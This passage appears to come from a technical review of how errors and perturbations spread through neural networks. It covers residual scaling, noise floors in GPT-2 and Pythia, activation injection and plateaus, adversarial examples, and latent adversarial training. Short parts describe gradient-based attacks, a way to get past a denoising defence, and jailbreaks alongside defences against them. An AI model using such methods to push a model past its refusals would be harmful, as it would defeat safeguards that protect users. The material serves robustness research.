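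Yu and Tomasi's simpler networks, which have no normalisation, are better evidence. A skip connection across a single layer is equivalent to adding 1 to certain weights of a plain layer, so the two designs can compute the same functions and differ only in where training starts and ends. The residual versions had larger cushions in all but two layers. With 44 layers, the residual versions misclassified 11.8% of images, compared with 22.1% for the plain ones. But Yu and Tomasi left out the added 1s when they measured the size of the weights, so in calculating the cushions they assumed noise proportional to the learned weights alone. That is reasonable if the hardware copies the skip connection exactly.

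### Where the normalisation goes

Transformers normalise in one of two places. A pre-norm block normalises only the branch's input, giving h + F(norm(h)), while a post-norm block normalises the sum, giving norm(h + F(h)). *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) shows that the pre-norm Jacobian still contains the identity matrix as a separate term. In a post-norm block, the Jacobian of the normalisation also multiplies the error copied by the skip connection.

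According to *Mix-LN* (2024), normalising after the skip connection's addition multiplies the copied part of the signal by about 1/σ at every block, where σ is the standard deviation of the sum. If the branch adds an unrelated signal as large as the incoming one, σ is √2, and 12 blocks reduce the copied part of an error to 1/64. But the branches also respond to the error. If each branch's output has the same relative error as its input, these responses exactly make up for the loss, and the whole error doesn't shrink even though the copied part does.

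Pre-norm networks don't normalise the residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output. *ResiDual* (2023) models these outputs as independent and equally large, so the stream's length grows like √l after l blocks. An error of fixed size is then a smaller fraction of the stream the later it enters. If each block's output has length 1, an error of length 0.1 is 10% of the stream after the first block but 1.25% after the 64th, when the stream is eight times as long.

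An error that enters early doesn't necessarily fade in this way. Each later branch receives a normalised copy of the stream, including the error. If each branch preserves the error's relative size, the error grows like √l along with the stream, so its share of the stream stays the same. The same relative error in every branch would then do the most damage in the early branches, because their outputs make up a larger share of the stream when they are added.

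*Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) applies a similar calculation to small random changes in the weights. The variance these changes cause at the output is the sum of every branch's share of the signal's variance. In pre-norm transformers, the share of branch l is 1/l, so the sum grows logarithmically, from 2.7 for 8 branches to 4.7 for 64. In post-norm transformers, every branch has the same share regardless of depth, so the sum grows eightfold over the same range. The measured output change was orders of magnitude larger in post-norm transformers. The calculation assumes that the weight changes are independent of the weights, but rounding errors may not be.

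### Amplification and the noise floor

Tarawneh's preprint from September 2026 tests whether these rules predict how much noise trained networks tolerate. To measure the amplification G introduced earlier, Tarawneh adds relative noise of size η throughout the network and compares the clean output probabilities p with the noisy ones p̃:

G = √(2·KL(p, p̃))/η, for very small η

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over inputs and noise. The earlier formula compared logits instead. The choice made little difference for ten-class image networks, but the logit version gave erratic results for language models.

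The theory predicts

G² = G₀² + κs²D

where G₀² comes from the first and last layers and κ is a constant that depends on the architecture and width. An error inside a branch enters the stream multiplied by s, so its squared effect is proportional to s², and D blocks contribute D such terms. With s = 1/√D, the total doesn't depend on depth. A plain network follows the formula with s = 1. The derivation assumes that an error's relative size changes by the same factor on the way to the output wherever it enters.

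The noise floor is the relative noise at which accuracy falls halfway to chance. For a ten-class network with 90% accuracy, that is the noise that lowers accuracy to 50%. If the damage depends only on η times G, the floor must be a constant divided by G. Across 13 trained designs, Tarawneh found

noise floor ≈ 1.45/G

with a spread of about 14% in the constant. This is a surprisingly good result, because Tarawneh measured G with noise of at most 1%, whereas the floors were typically between 10% and 80%. It also held when the gap between the two highest logits changed. Training with softened or partly wrong labels changed the typical gap up to fivefold but moved the floor by at most 16%.

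The clearest test of branch scale used fully connected networks with 32 neurons per layer, trained to classify pictures of clothing. One group scaled its branches by 1/√D, where D is the number of layers, and the other used a fixed scale of 1/√8, so the two designs were identical at 8 layers. As depth increased from 8 to 64 layers, the noise floor rose from 0.38 to 0.41 with depth-scaled branches but fell to 0.20 with fixed-scale branches. Both groups had skip connections, so the scale must explain the difference.

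G² grew about linearly with depth in both the plain and the fixed-scale networks. The slope was 17 times as steep in the plain networks, whereas scaling with s² alone would make it 8 times as steep, so the proportionality to s² does not hold exactly across the two designs. Under a common rounding rule, each doubling of depth required 1.24 extra bits in the plain networks, 0.42 in the fixed-scale networks, and none in the depth-scaled networks.

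Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 don't provide the same support. Their floors hardly changed with depth when the branch scale was fixed at 1/√8, or even without skip connections, because training had made the networks shrink errors slightly instead of passing them on at constant size. The floor was also flat in a pre-norm version, as Tarawneh had predicted, but it was flat without normalisation too, so this result doesn't show that normalisation removed a penalty. In small image transformers with depth-scaled branches, the floor rose from 0.40 at 2 layers to 0.55 at 32.

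Tarawneh also compared how quickly the floor and G changed with depth. The two rates agreed within their uncertainty in 12 of the 13 designs. In most of those 12, both rates were close to zero, which makes agreement easier. The exception was the plain fully connected network, which had the strongest dependence on depth and lost tolerance faster than predicted from G. The mismatch was smaller in wider networks.

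### Do the laws hold for pretrained language models?

Tarawneh ran the same measurements on nine published language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, and defined the floor as the noise level at which next-word accuracy halves. The linearity ratio compares G measured at 0.2% noise with G measured at 1% noise. It should be 1 if the noise is small enough for the theory to apply.

| Model | Layers | Width | Noise floor | G | Floor × G | Linearity ratio |
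|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 0.146 | 7.26 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 0.205 | 5.49 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 0.261 | 3.85 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 0.301 | 3.39 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 0.050 | 84.82 | 4.22 | 1.87 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 0.080 | 52.70 | 4.21 | 1.56 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.126 | 29.69 | 3.73 | 1.01 |
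| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.218 | 5.55 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.202 | 7.52 | 1.52 | 1.01 |

Between the 12-layer and 48-layer GPT-2 models, the noise floor doubled and G halved, so their product stayed almost constant. That product was closer to 1 than to the 1.45 found in the image networks, so using 1.45 would overestimate GPT-2's noise floors by 28% to 44%.

The deeper GPT-2 models are also wider, so width alone might explain why they are more robust. In Tarawneh's plain fully connected networks, widening the layers from 32 to 128 neurons made the logit version of G² grow eight times more slowly with depth, though the networks Tarawneh trained were all small and trained only briefly. Separating the effect of depth from that of width would require language models of equal width and different depth.

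The two smallest Pythia models fail the linearity check, so the theory makes no prediction for them. Pythia-410M passes, but 1.45/G predicts a floor of 0.049, well below the measured 0.126. Scaling the noise separately for each channel reduced the product of the floor and G from 3.73 to 1.8, which suggests that a few unusually large channels are involved. Tarawneh has no explanation for the outlier.

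## What happens to a perturbation inside a language model?

The noise floors of GPT-2 and Pythia measure how much noise each model tolerates, but not what happens to a perturbation between the layer where it enters and the output. To study this, researchers add a known change to the residual stream and track it through the later layers. Some have concluded that the stream recovers, but part of their evidence would look the same if the later layers had corrected nothing.

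### The injection experiment

The experimenter runs the model on a text and records the residual stream at every layer and token. A second run on the same text is identical up to layer l, where the stream at one or more tokens changes from h to

h + αv

Here v is a vector of length 1, and α sets the size of the change. The remaining layers then run normally. The accumulated error δ at every later layer and token is the perturbed stream minus the clean one.

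Besides the length of δ, the projection δ·v and cosine similarity are useful measures at intermediate layers. The projection measures how much of δ still lies along the injected direction. Cosine similarity compares the two streams and equals 1 when they point the same way. At the output, the KL divergence measures how much the perturbation changes the next-word probabilities.

The direction of v can matter as much as its size. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) changed the text that GPT-2-XL wrote by adding vectors computed from contrasting words, such as "Anger" minus "Calm". Random vectors of similar length did not noticeably change the kind of text the model wrote or how coherent it was.

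### How attention spreads a change

Each transformer block has a feed-forward branch and an attention branch. The feed-forward branch processes each token separately, so only the attention branch can carry a change from one token to another. It gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how well the tokens' vectors match. A change to one token therefore reaches later tokens, starting in the next layer, but never earlier ones.

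Suppose a token attends to two earlier tokens, with values 4 and 10, using weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It receives 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. If a perturbation raises the second value to 11, it receives 5.4. But the perturbation may also make the second token a better match. If this raises the second weight to 0.3 and lowers the first to 0.7, the attending token receives 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 11 = 6.1, and the error is 0.9 instead of 0.2.

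Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, separated these two effects mathematically, then estimated the worst-case gain of each attention layer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The gain was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly in proportion to √N, where N is the number of tokens. Because an average of errors can't be larger than the largest of them, they attribute amplification beyond that of the weight matrices entirely to the shifting attention weights.

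That is true of any single token but not of the text as a whole. If N tokens copy the same perturbed token, each has the full error, and the combined error is √N times as long as one token's error. The measured growth with √N could therefore come partly from copying.

Jaca and colleagues also tested how attention affects the text the model generates. They limited how far back each token could attend, made tiny changes to the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), and had the model always choose the most likely next token. Then they counted how many tokens two slightly different runs produced before their outputs first differed.

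When tokens could attend only to themselves, the runs never diverged. With very short attention windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they agreed until the perturbed prompt had left the window, and never diverged after that. With long windows, they diverged, but later.

### Growth, a plateau and a late contraction

In the same model, Jaca and colleagues followed a small change to one token's embedding through all 28 layers. The length of the change grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle layers, and fell in the last few. The pattern was qualitatively the same in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini.

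On the plateau, the length of the error was proportional to the length of the injected vector. The fitted exponent was 0.993 ± 0.007, where 1 means exact proportionality, so the small-error rule held across many layers. The injected vectors were only 0.00025 to 0.0005 long, and the rounding step for a 16-bit number between 0.5 and 1 is about 0.0005, so the error might have been rounding noise. The proportionality helps to rule this out, because rounding noise would not have doubled whenever the injected vector doubled.

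It is more surprising that the error shrinks at the end, because the skip connections copy it from block to block and a branch response unrelated to the error can only make it longer. To shrink the error, the late branches must add an output that points against it. Yet Jaca and colleagues found that the feed-forward branch amplified random errors in all but the first few layers, and most strongly towards the end. The average gain for random directions therefore doesn't predict what happens to an error that has already passed through 20 layers.

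Jaca and colleagues interpret the contraction as the network settling on a sharper prediction. That may be right, but the contraction isn't necessarily error correction, because the late layers may shrink the difference between any two streams, including those of two ordinary texts. Comparing injected errors with differences of the same size between the streams of ordinary texts would show whether the layers shrink the errors more.

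A smaller error in the last layers can still affect the text later. In about 90% of the pairs, both runs produced identical tokens at first, and the distance between their final activations sometimes fell. But the difference persisted and eventually led to different tokens. After that, each run continued from different text, and the two diverged quickly.

### Does the residual stream recover?

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, make the most explicit claim of recovery, concluding that the network actively attenuates perturbations. They injected concept vectors of length 6 into one of five sentences at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. A concept vector is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of texts, such as sentences about betrayal and sentences about kept promises. Over the later layers, the projection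 onto the injected direction decayed exponentially, and the cosine similarity between the perturbed and clean streams returned towards 1.

A rising cosine between the clean and perturbed streams is weak evidence that later blocks correct the error. Suppose the clean stream has length 10 and the error δ is perpendicular to it with length 6. The cosine is then 0.86. If later blocks lengthen the clean stream to 60 and leave the error unchanged, the cosine rises to 0.995. Residual streams usually do grow with depth, so the cosine can approach 1 without any correction. The noise-to-signal ratio that Zhou and colleagues used for quantization error has the same limitation, so the absolute length of δ is also needed.

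The decaying projection is better evidence, because growth of the stream doesn't affect it. The skip connections alone would keep it constant, so later blocks must have written something with the opposite sign along the injected direction. But this is only one of 4,096 directions, so the projection can decay while the error stays the same length, as when an error of (6, 0) becomes (0, 6).

Other measurements by Hahami and colleagues suggest that the change had moved. They prompted the model to identify which sentence contained an injected thought. In layer 3, right after the injection, all 32 attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention branch) increased their attention most to the correct sentence in every trial. The researchers then applied the model's output matrix to the stream at intermediate layers to find the favoured answer at the final token. This was the correct sentence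 in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% for guessing. The location of the injection was becoming easier to read from another token while the projection was shrinking.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that the perturbation has gone. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) perturbed the activations for one of two sentences in eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They either added noise to the attention and feed-forward outputs in every layer or applied dropout, scaling up the remaining entries to compensate. When asked which sentence had been perturbed, all eight models were at least about 80% accurate at suitable perturbation strengths, and most reached 100%.

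With a dropout rate p, the typical relative error in each output is √(p/(1 − p)). Llama-3.1-8B began to answer questions about the perturbation better than chance at rates above 0.06, an error of about 25%. At a rate of 0.46, an error of 92%, it still answered at least 95% of simple questions about the sentences correctly. Over that range, the perturbation affected the model's answers about the perturbation itself while leaving its simple answers largely intact.

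Some later layers seem to restore specific information. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models, which start with a row of blank tokens and fill them in over many steps. They trained small networks called probes to estimate, from a single token's activations, the fraction of blanks already filled. They then took the difference between the average activations at two stages of the process and added it to the activations at layer 6 of LLaDA, to mimic more or fewer blanks having been filled.

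The probes' estimate drifted back towards the true fraction in later layers. By the final blocks it nearly matched the estimate from the clean run, except when the injected vector pointed to an extreme stage, such as having no blanks left. Rulli and colleagues conclude that the models recompute the fraction several times. This is plausible because the blank tokens are still there to be counted. But a probe for one quantity can't show whether the rest of the perturbation has disappeared.

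*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports on perturbations made about an eighth of the way through several language models. Later layers partly repaired changes confined to a small group of directions closely tied to the next-word prediction. Small changes spread over the thousands of remaining directions could shift the prediction more than completely randomising one of these small groups. Tracking only a few directions can therefore miss most of a perturbation's effect.

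### Stable regions and activation plateaus

The small-error rule can't fully describe the effects of larger perturbations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) proposed that real activations sit on "activation plateaus", where small changes barely affect the output. They tested this in GPT-2 small by changing the last token's activation after the first block.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, extended the test to the OLMo and Qwen2 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activations A and B of the last token in two prompts, then replaced A with

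A + t(B − A)

for 50 values of t between 0 and 1. At each step they measured how far the final activations had moved from those of the clean run.

Along the path between two dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" in place of "very", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped sharply, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the parts with little change stable regions. Between similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the smallest model's output changed almost evenly along the whole path.

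They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models gave almost straight lines. Stable regions are also much larger than the regions in which the network is exactly linear. The path between two dissimilar prompts seemed to cross a single boundary between stable regions, although hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer alone changed sign along it.

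Stable regions are compatible with the proportional growth that Jaca and colleagues measured. The slope inside a stable region is small but need not be zero, so a tiny perturbation can still change the output in proportion to its size. This holds only until the perturbation is large enough to reach the boundary, so a gain measured with tiny perturbations can greatly underestimate the effect of a large one.

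The depth at which the perturbation is applied also affects the shape. In Qwen2-1.5B, the jump was smoother when Janiak and colleagues applied the perturbation after the seventh layer instead of the first. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the perturbation and the measurement, a finding that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim credit to Shinkle and Heimersheim's *Activation plateaus* (2025).

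### Random directions and real ones

If a model uses information along particular directions, a random perturbation should affect its output less than an equally large step towards another real activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues found this in GPT-2. Their *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also tested artificial activations, built from features found by a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to split activations into simpler components). Real activations are surrounded by plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the output. The artificial ones lacked these plateaus, even when their statistics were similar to those of real activations. So the plateaus aren't simply a result of later layers being insensitive to small changes everywhere.

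However, comparing random and real directions can mislead, because a step from activation A towards activation B adds a multiple of B − A and so also removes part of A. Going halfway removes half of A, while adding a random vector leaves A in place. Lee (2024) identified this flaw in two of the earlier experiments on GPT-2 and proposed random directions that have realistic statistics but don't involve the original activation. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used this baseline and perturbed layer 6 of GPT-2 small over about two million tokens. The perturbations had lengths of up to 101, while the average distance between two real activations was 82.

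Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid the problem by rotating the activation. A rotation by an angle θ towards a perpendicular direction d replaces a with

cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

Rotating an activation by a given angle keeps its length constant and removes the same amount of the original activation in every direction. A 30° rotation changes the activation by 52% of its length. The researchers rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and measured the resulting change in the second-to-last layer. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which this change crossed a set threshold, which marked the end of the plateau.

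They then mixed pairs of directions. If only the size of a perturbation matters, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions should end the plateau at the same size as either direction alone. An exponent p measures departures from this rule, which holds exactly at p = 2. Above 2, the mixture must be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). The measured p was about 2.3 for concept directions such as wealth and gender, and about 2 for random directions.

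Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take this as evidence that language models suppress interference between features while letting strong features through. The difference was consistent across the six models but small. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to be only 4.6% larger than a pure direction. The difference could also arise without a mechanism that repairs the stream, because a layer that reads each feature separately and responds only weakly to small values would be less sensitive to a mixture, whose components are each smaller.

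The two studies also differ on Gemma models. Janiak and colleagues call Gemma a notable exception to the stable regions they found, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used Gemma-2-9B as their main example of a plateau. The studies may have tested different versions of Gemma, and they also perturbed activations differently, since one used a rotation and the other a straight line between two activations.

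### Removing a whole layer

Skipping a layer also perturbs the residual stream. It subtracts whatever the layer would have added, so the size of the perturbation varies from layer to layer. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) say that earlier researchers could often skip, fold or merge transformer layers with little effect on many tasks, citing *The remarkable robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) among others. Multi-step mathematics is more sensitive, so Zhang's team used school mathematics problems to follow the effect of each removal, mainly in Qwen3-8B.

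Let Δₗ be what layer l adds to the stream in the clean run, and Δ̃ₗ what it adds after the removal of an earlier layer s. The disturbance is

D(s, l) = ‖Δₗ − Δ̃ₗ‖ / ‖Δₗ‖

A value of 0.5 means that layer l's contribution has changed by half its normal length. Removing middle layers tended to disturb later layers most. The same was true when Zhang, Shen and colleagues skipped a layer only while the model read the prompt, so that the damage reached the generated tokens through attention.

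In another version of the experiment, Zhang, Shen and colleagues subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and recomputed only that later layer, so the layers in between couldn't amplify the error or offset it through self-repair. Middle layers still caused the largest disturbances, so amplification by the layers in between can't fully explain the pattern. But the researchers didn't scale the removed vectors to equal size, so the middle layers may have caused larger disturbances simply because their contributions were larger.

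### Does an early or a late injection do more?

The experiments that compare different depths disagree, much as the experiments on image classifiers did.

| Experiment | Model | Injected change | Where it had more effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Concept vector of length 2 to 20 in one of ten sentences | Early: the model located up to 88% at layer 2, but did no better than chance from layer 11 |
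| Fornasiere and colleagues | Eight models | Noise or dropout in one sentence | Early: perturbing the first third of the layers worked slightly better than perturbing all |
| Janiak and colleagues | Qwen2-1.5B | Stepwise replacement of the last token's activation | Early: sharper jump after layer 1 than after layer 7 |
| Rulli and colleagues | LLaDA and Dream | Difference between average activations, at all tokens | Late: strongest effect in the final layers |
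| Zhang, Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Removal of a layer's contribution | Middle |

Hahami and colleagues also measured the direct effect on the output, averaged over vectors of length 1 to 5. An injection at layer 0 raised the logit for "YES" relative to "NO" by 1.65, while injections at layer 16 and beyond lowered it by only about 0.4. The shifts were almost identical when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the model wasn't necessarily reporting the injection.

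Late injections may fail because they leave too few layers for attention to carry the change to the final token and for later layers to turn it into an answer. This is more convincing than the other proposed explanation, that recovery removes the perturbation before it can affect the answer. If each layer removes part of a perturbation, recovery should weaken early injections more than late ones, because they pass through more layers. The injected vectors also had the same absolute length at every depth, so they were probably a smaller fraction of the residual stream in later layers.

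Neither disadvantage applied to the late injections by Rulli and colleagues. They changed every token, including the blanks the model was about to fill in, so the change didn't have to spread between tokens through attention. The size of the injected vector also scaled with the normal differences between activations at that layer. At layer 29 of LLaDA, random vectors of the same length changed the predictions about half as much, measured by KL divergence. In the early layers, the effects of the two kinds of vector were largely indistinguishable, as expected if later layers recompute the number of blanks.

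## How do adversarial perturbations differ from random noise, and can training reduce the damage?

In several of the language-model experiments, a random vector had less effect than a vector of the same length that carried information. An adversary goes further by calculating which small change will do the most harm.

### Why direction matters

If a layer multiplies the first of two coordinates by 3 and the second by 0.3, an error of 0.1 grows to 0.3 in the first coordinate but shrinks to 0.03 in the second. An adversary who knows the layer puts the whole error into the first coordinate, for a gain of 3. A random error has half its energy there on average, so it does nearly as much harm, with a root-mean-square gain of 2.1.

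The difference is much larger in a wide layer that stretches few directions. Suppose a layer has 1,000 coordinates and multiplies one by 3 and the other 999 by 0.3. Only a thousandth of a random error's energy lies along the stretched coordinate. The table shows how both kinds of error change through a stack of these layers, all stretching the same coordinate.

| Layers passed | Growth of an adversarial error | Growth of a random error (root mean square) |
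|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 81 | 2.6 |

The random error shrinks at first, then grows once the part along the stretched coordinate is larger than the rest. From then on both errors triple at every layer, but the adversarial one stays about 32 times as large. This ratio is √1,000, the maximum between the best direction and a random one for small errors in 1,000 inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its maximum is about 388.

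An error grows this fast only if successive layers stretch the same directions, so an attack must account for the Jacobians of the whole network. Attack algorithms do this by calculating the gradient of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) with respect to the input. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger attacks repeat this in several smaller steps.

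### The error amplification effect

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, tried to clean attacked photographs before passing them to Inception v3, an image classifier. They trained a second network, the denoiser, to make the pixels match those of the original photograph. The denoiser removed much of the noise, but the classifier still failed. To find out why, they measured the relative error at each layer, using sums of absolute values, and averaged it over 30 attacked images.

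The denoised images began with much less error than the attacked ones, but the error grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to that of the attacked images and far above that of images with Gaussian noise. Liao and colleagues called this the error amplification effect, a term that *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also applies to ordinary denoising autoencoders.

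Training the same denoiser to match the classifier's logits instead of the pixels reduced the error in the final layer to about the level of random noise. The images, however, now contained more pixel noise than before denoising. Much of the added noise must therefore have pointed in directions that the classifier ignores, or that offset the attack.

| Defence | Remaining pixel error | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, attacked images |
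|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 76.7% | 14.4% |
| Simple autoencoder, trained on pixels | 0.036 | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| Better denoiser, trained on pixels | 0.016 | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| Better denoiser, trained on logits | Higher than with no defence | 76.2% | 69.2% |

The better denoiser removed 62% of the pixel error without improving accuracy. If the small-error rule held and the error's direction stayed the same, the error at the top layer would also have fallen by 62%. Either the denoiser removed mostly harmless noise, or the attack was so strong that the error at the top layer had already levelled off.

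The 69.2% applies only to an attacker who knows the classifier but not the denoiser. Someone who knew both could calculate the gradient through both networks and use it to search for a perturbation that still causes errors after denoising.

Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for Well-Known CNNs*, made a similar comparison with five image classifiers and three attacks. They also passed the attacked images through a denoiser before classifying them. In most cases, the normalised Euclidean distance from the clean activations rose sharply in the final fully connected layer, whereas Liao and colleagues had seen gradual growth. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) fluctuated and then vanished at the last layer.

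The denoiser still did not protect accuracy, so a small cosine distance at the output does not guarantee that the predicted class is unchanged. For example, logits of (10, 9.9) and (9.9, 10) have a cosine distance of only 0.00005 but favour different classes.

### Are deeper networks easier to attack?

Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, claims that susceptibility to attack grows significantly with depth. The evidence is a measure called the susceptibility ratio:

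ψ = |h(x + δ) − h(x)| / |δ|

Here h is the network's output and δ is a perturbation that an attack algorithm chose to change h as much as possible. The bars stand for the root mean square of the entries. Kent takes the geometric mean of ψ over many images and attack sizes. The ratio stayed fairly stable when the attack size varied by a factor of 1,000, as the small-error rule predicts.

In ResNet18, the adversarial perturbation grew 747-fold over 18 layers, or by a factor of 1.44 per layer. Part of this growth comes from measuring size by root mean square, which averages over entries, and an image has far more entries than the network's 101 class scores. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, the growth in ordinary (Euclidean) length would be about 19-fold, or a factor of 1.18 per layer. This correction is the same for every network with the same inputs and outputs, so it doesn't affect comparisons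 between networks of different depths.

Kent also built plain convolutional networks of different depths. The table gives the ratios for networks with 32 channels.

| Layers | Untrained, random inputs | Trained, photographs of food |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1,470 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2,144 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 2,361 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 |

In untrained networks, the growth is roughly exponential up to 32 layers. In the trained networks, most of the increase comes in the first eight layers, and the 64-layer network is slightly less susceptible than the 8-layer one. Among trained ResNets, going from 18 to 152 layers raised the ratio only from 781 to 847. The claim therefore holds for shallow plain networks but is weak for deep or residual ones. The ratios are much higher after training, but training may not be the only cause, because the two columns also use different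 inputs.

The ratio doesn't account for the size of the logits, but higher ratios still went with lower accuracy under attack, with a correlation of −0.91 at an attack size of 0.01.

### Attacking the hidden layers during training

Adversarial training, the standard defence, adds an adversarial perturbation to each training image and trains the network to still give the correct label. Finding a new perturbation for every image takes time, and the training usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

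*Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (2017) presents a method that needs less computation and perturbs the hidden layers too. At each layer, it stores the gradients from the previous batch of images and adds their scaled signs to the activations of the current batch. The gradients therefore come from other images, usually of other classes. Adding these perturbations to the input of an ordinary network hardly reduced its accuracy, but adding them to all the layers reduced it from 92.4% to as low as 14.2%. The fast gradient sign attack on the input reduced it to 33.9%.

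Training with this noise improved accuracy on clean images. A 56-layer ResNet rose from 91.5% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10, and AlexNet rose from 56.1% to 59.2% on ImageNet. The gain was larger when the noise reached the deeper layers. A VGG network scored 89.5% when only its first stage received noise and 91.3% when all five stages did.

Robustness to attack followed a different pattern. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, hidden-layer training gave better accuracy on clean images and under weak attacks, but training on attacked inputs gave better protection under strong ones:

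| Training | Clean images | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 67.5% | 34.7% |
| Attacks on the input | 88.7% | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Noise in the hidden layers | 91.2% | 88.0% | 68.4% |

All of these attacks used a single gradient step, so the figures probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker.

The singular values of the Jacobian may explain the difference. In a small tanh network, training on attacked inputs reduced the gain in every direction, including those the network stretched most. Hidden-layer training reduced it mainly in the weaker directions and preserved more of the response to real differences between images.

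In *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) calculated the hidden-layer noise from the current batch over several steps. This adds little computation per step, because ordinary training already calculates the gradients that the method needs. They trained VGG-16 networks with noise in different groups of layers and found that adding it to the first four layers worked best. When they perturbed only one layer, the benefit was smaller for deeper layers.

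Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers matter more for robustness, citing a bound in which early noise passes through more weight matrices than late noise. But under this bound, early noise does more damage only if the matrices amplify it. A simpler explanation is that the attacks in their tests entered at the input, so noise in the first layers resembled those attacks most closely.

Training with hidden-layer noise kept accuracy on clean images at 91.7%, close to the 92.1% of ordinary training, whereas training with multi-step attacks on the input lowered it to 83.1%. But the network trained on input attacks was more accurate under a multi-step attack, at 41.4% compared with 28.9% for hidden-layer noise. Hidden-layer noise did somewhat better under two other attacks.

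It also helped with corruptions such as blur, reducing a standard measure of error from 100 for the ordinary network to 75.7. Gaussian noise on the training images alone raised it to 117.2.

### Latent adversarial training of language models

An attacker can change the brightness of a pixel slightly, but can't change a word by a small amount. For language models, researchers therefore add the perturbation to the embeddings or, in latent adversarial training, to the residual stream. Let f be the part of the model up to the chosen layer and g the rest. The training goal is

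min over the weights, max over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

where x is the prompt, y the desired answer, ỹ the undesired one and L the loss for an answer. An inner search finds the perturbation δ, within a size limit, that makes the undesired answer most likely relative to the desired one. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reverse this.

This targeted version requires an example of the bad answer. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) also describes an untargeted version, which only pushes the model away from the desired answer, so it works even when nobody can predict how the model will fail. The paper applies latent perturbations to a milder problem than attacks, which is that models tend to answer differently when a question is reworded.

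*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the targeted version as a baseline defence against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. The training allows perturbations of length up to 6 at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Each search for a perturbation takes 16 steps, and training takes 500 steps. The same limit allows a larger relative change in the early layers, where the residual stream is usually shorter.

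The best layer to perturb may be an early one here too. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) perturbs the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B, which Casper and colleagues had found to work best, and compares the result with training on perturbed embeddings. It reports that latent adversarial training improves the model's internal representation of refusal.

More recent versions change the training material or reduce the computation needed. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses statements from personality tests. The perturbation pushes the model towards agreeing with an undesirable statement, and the training teaches it to disagree. The paper argues that hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does, so training there may produce more lasting changes. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training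 via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better trade-off between robustness and computation without retraining all the model's parameters.

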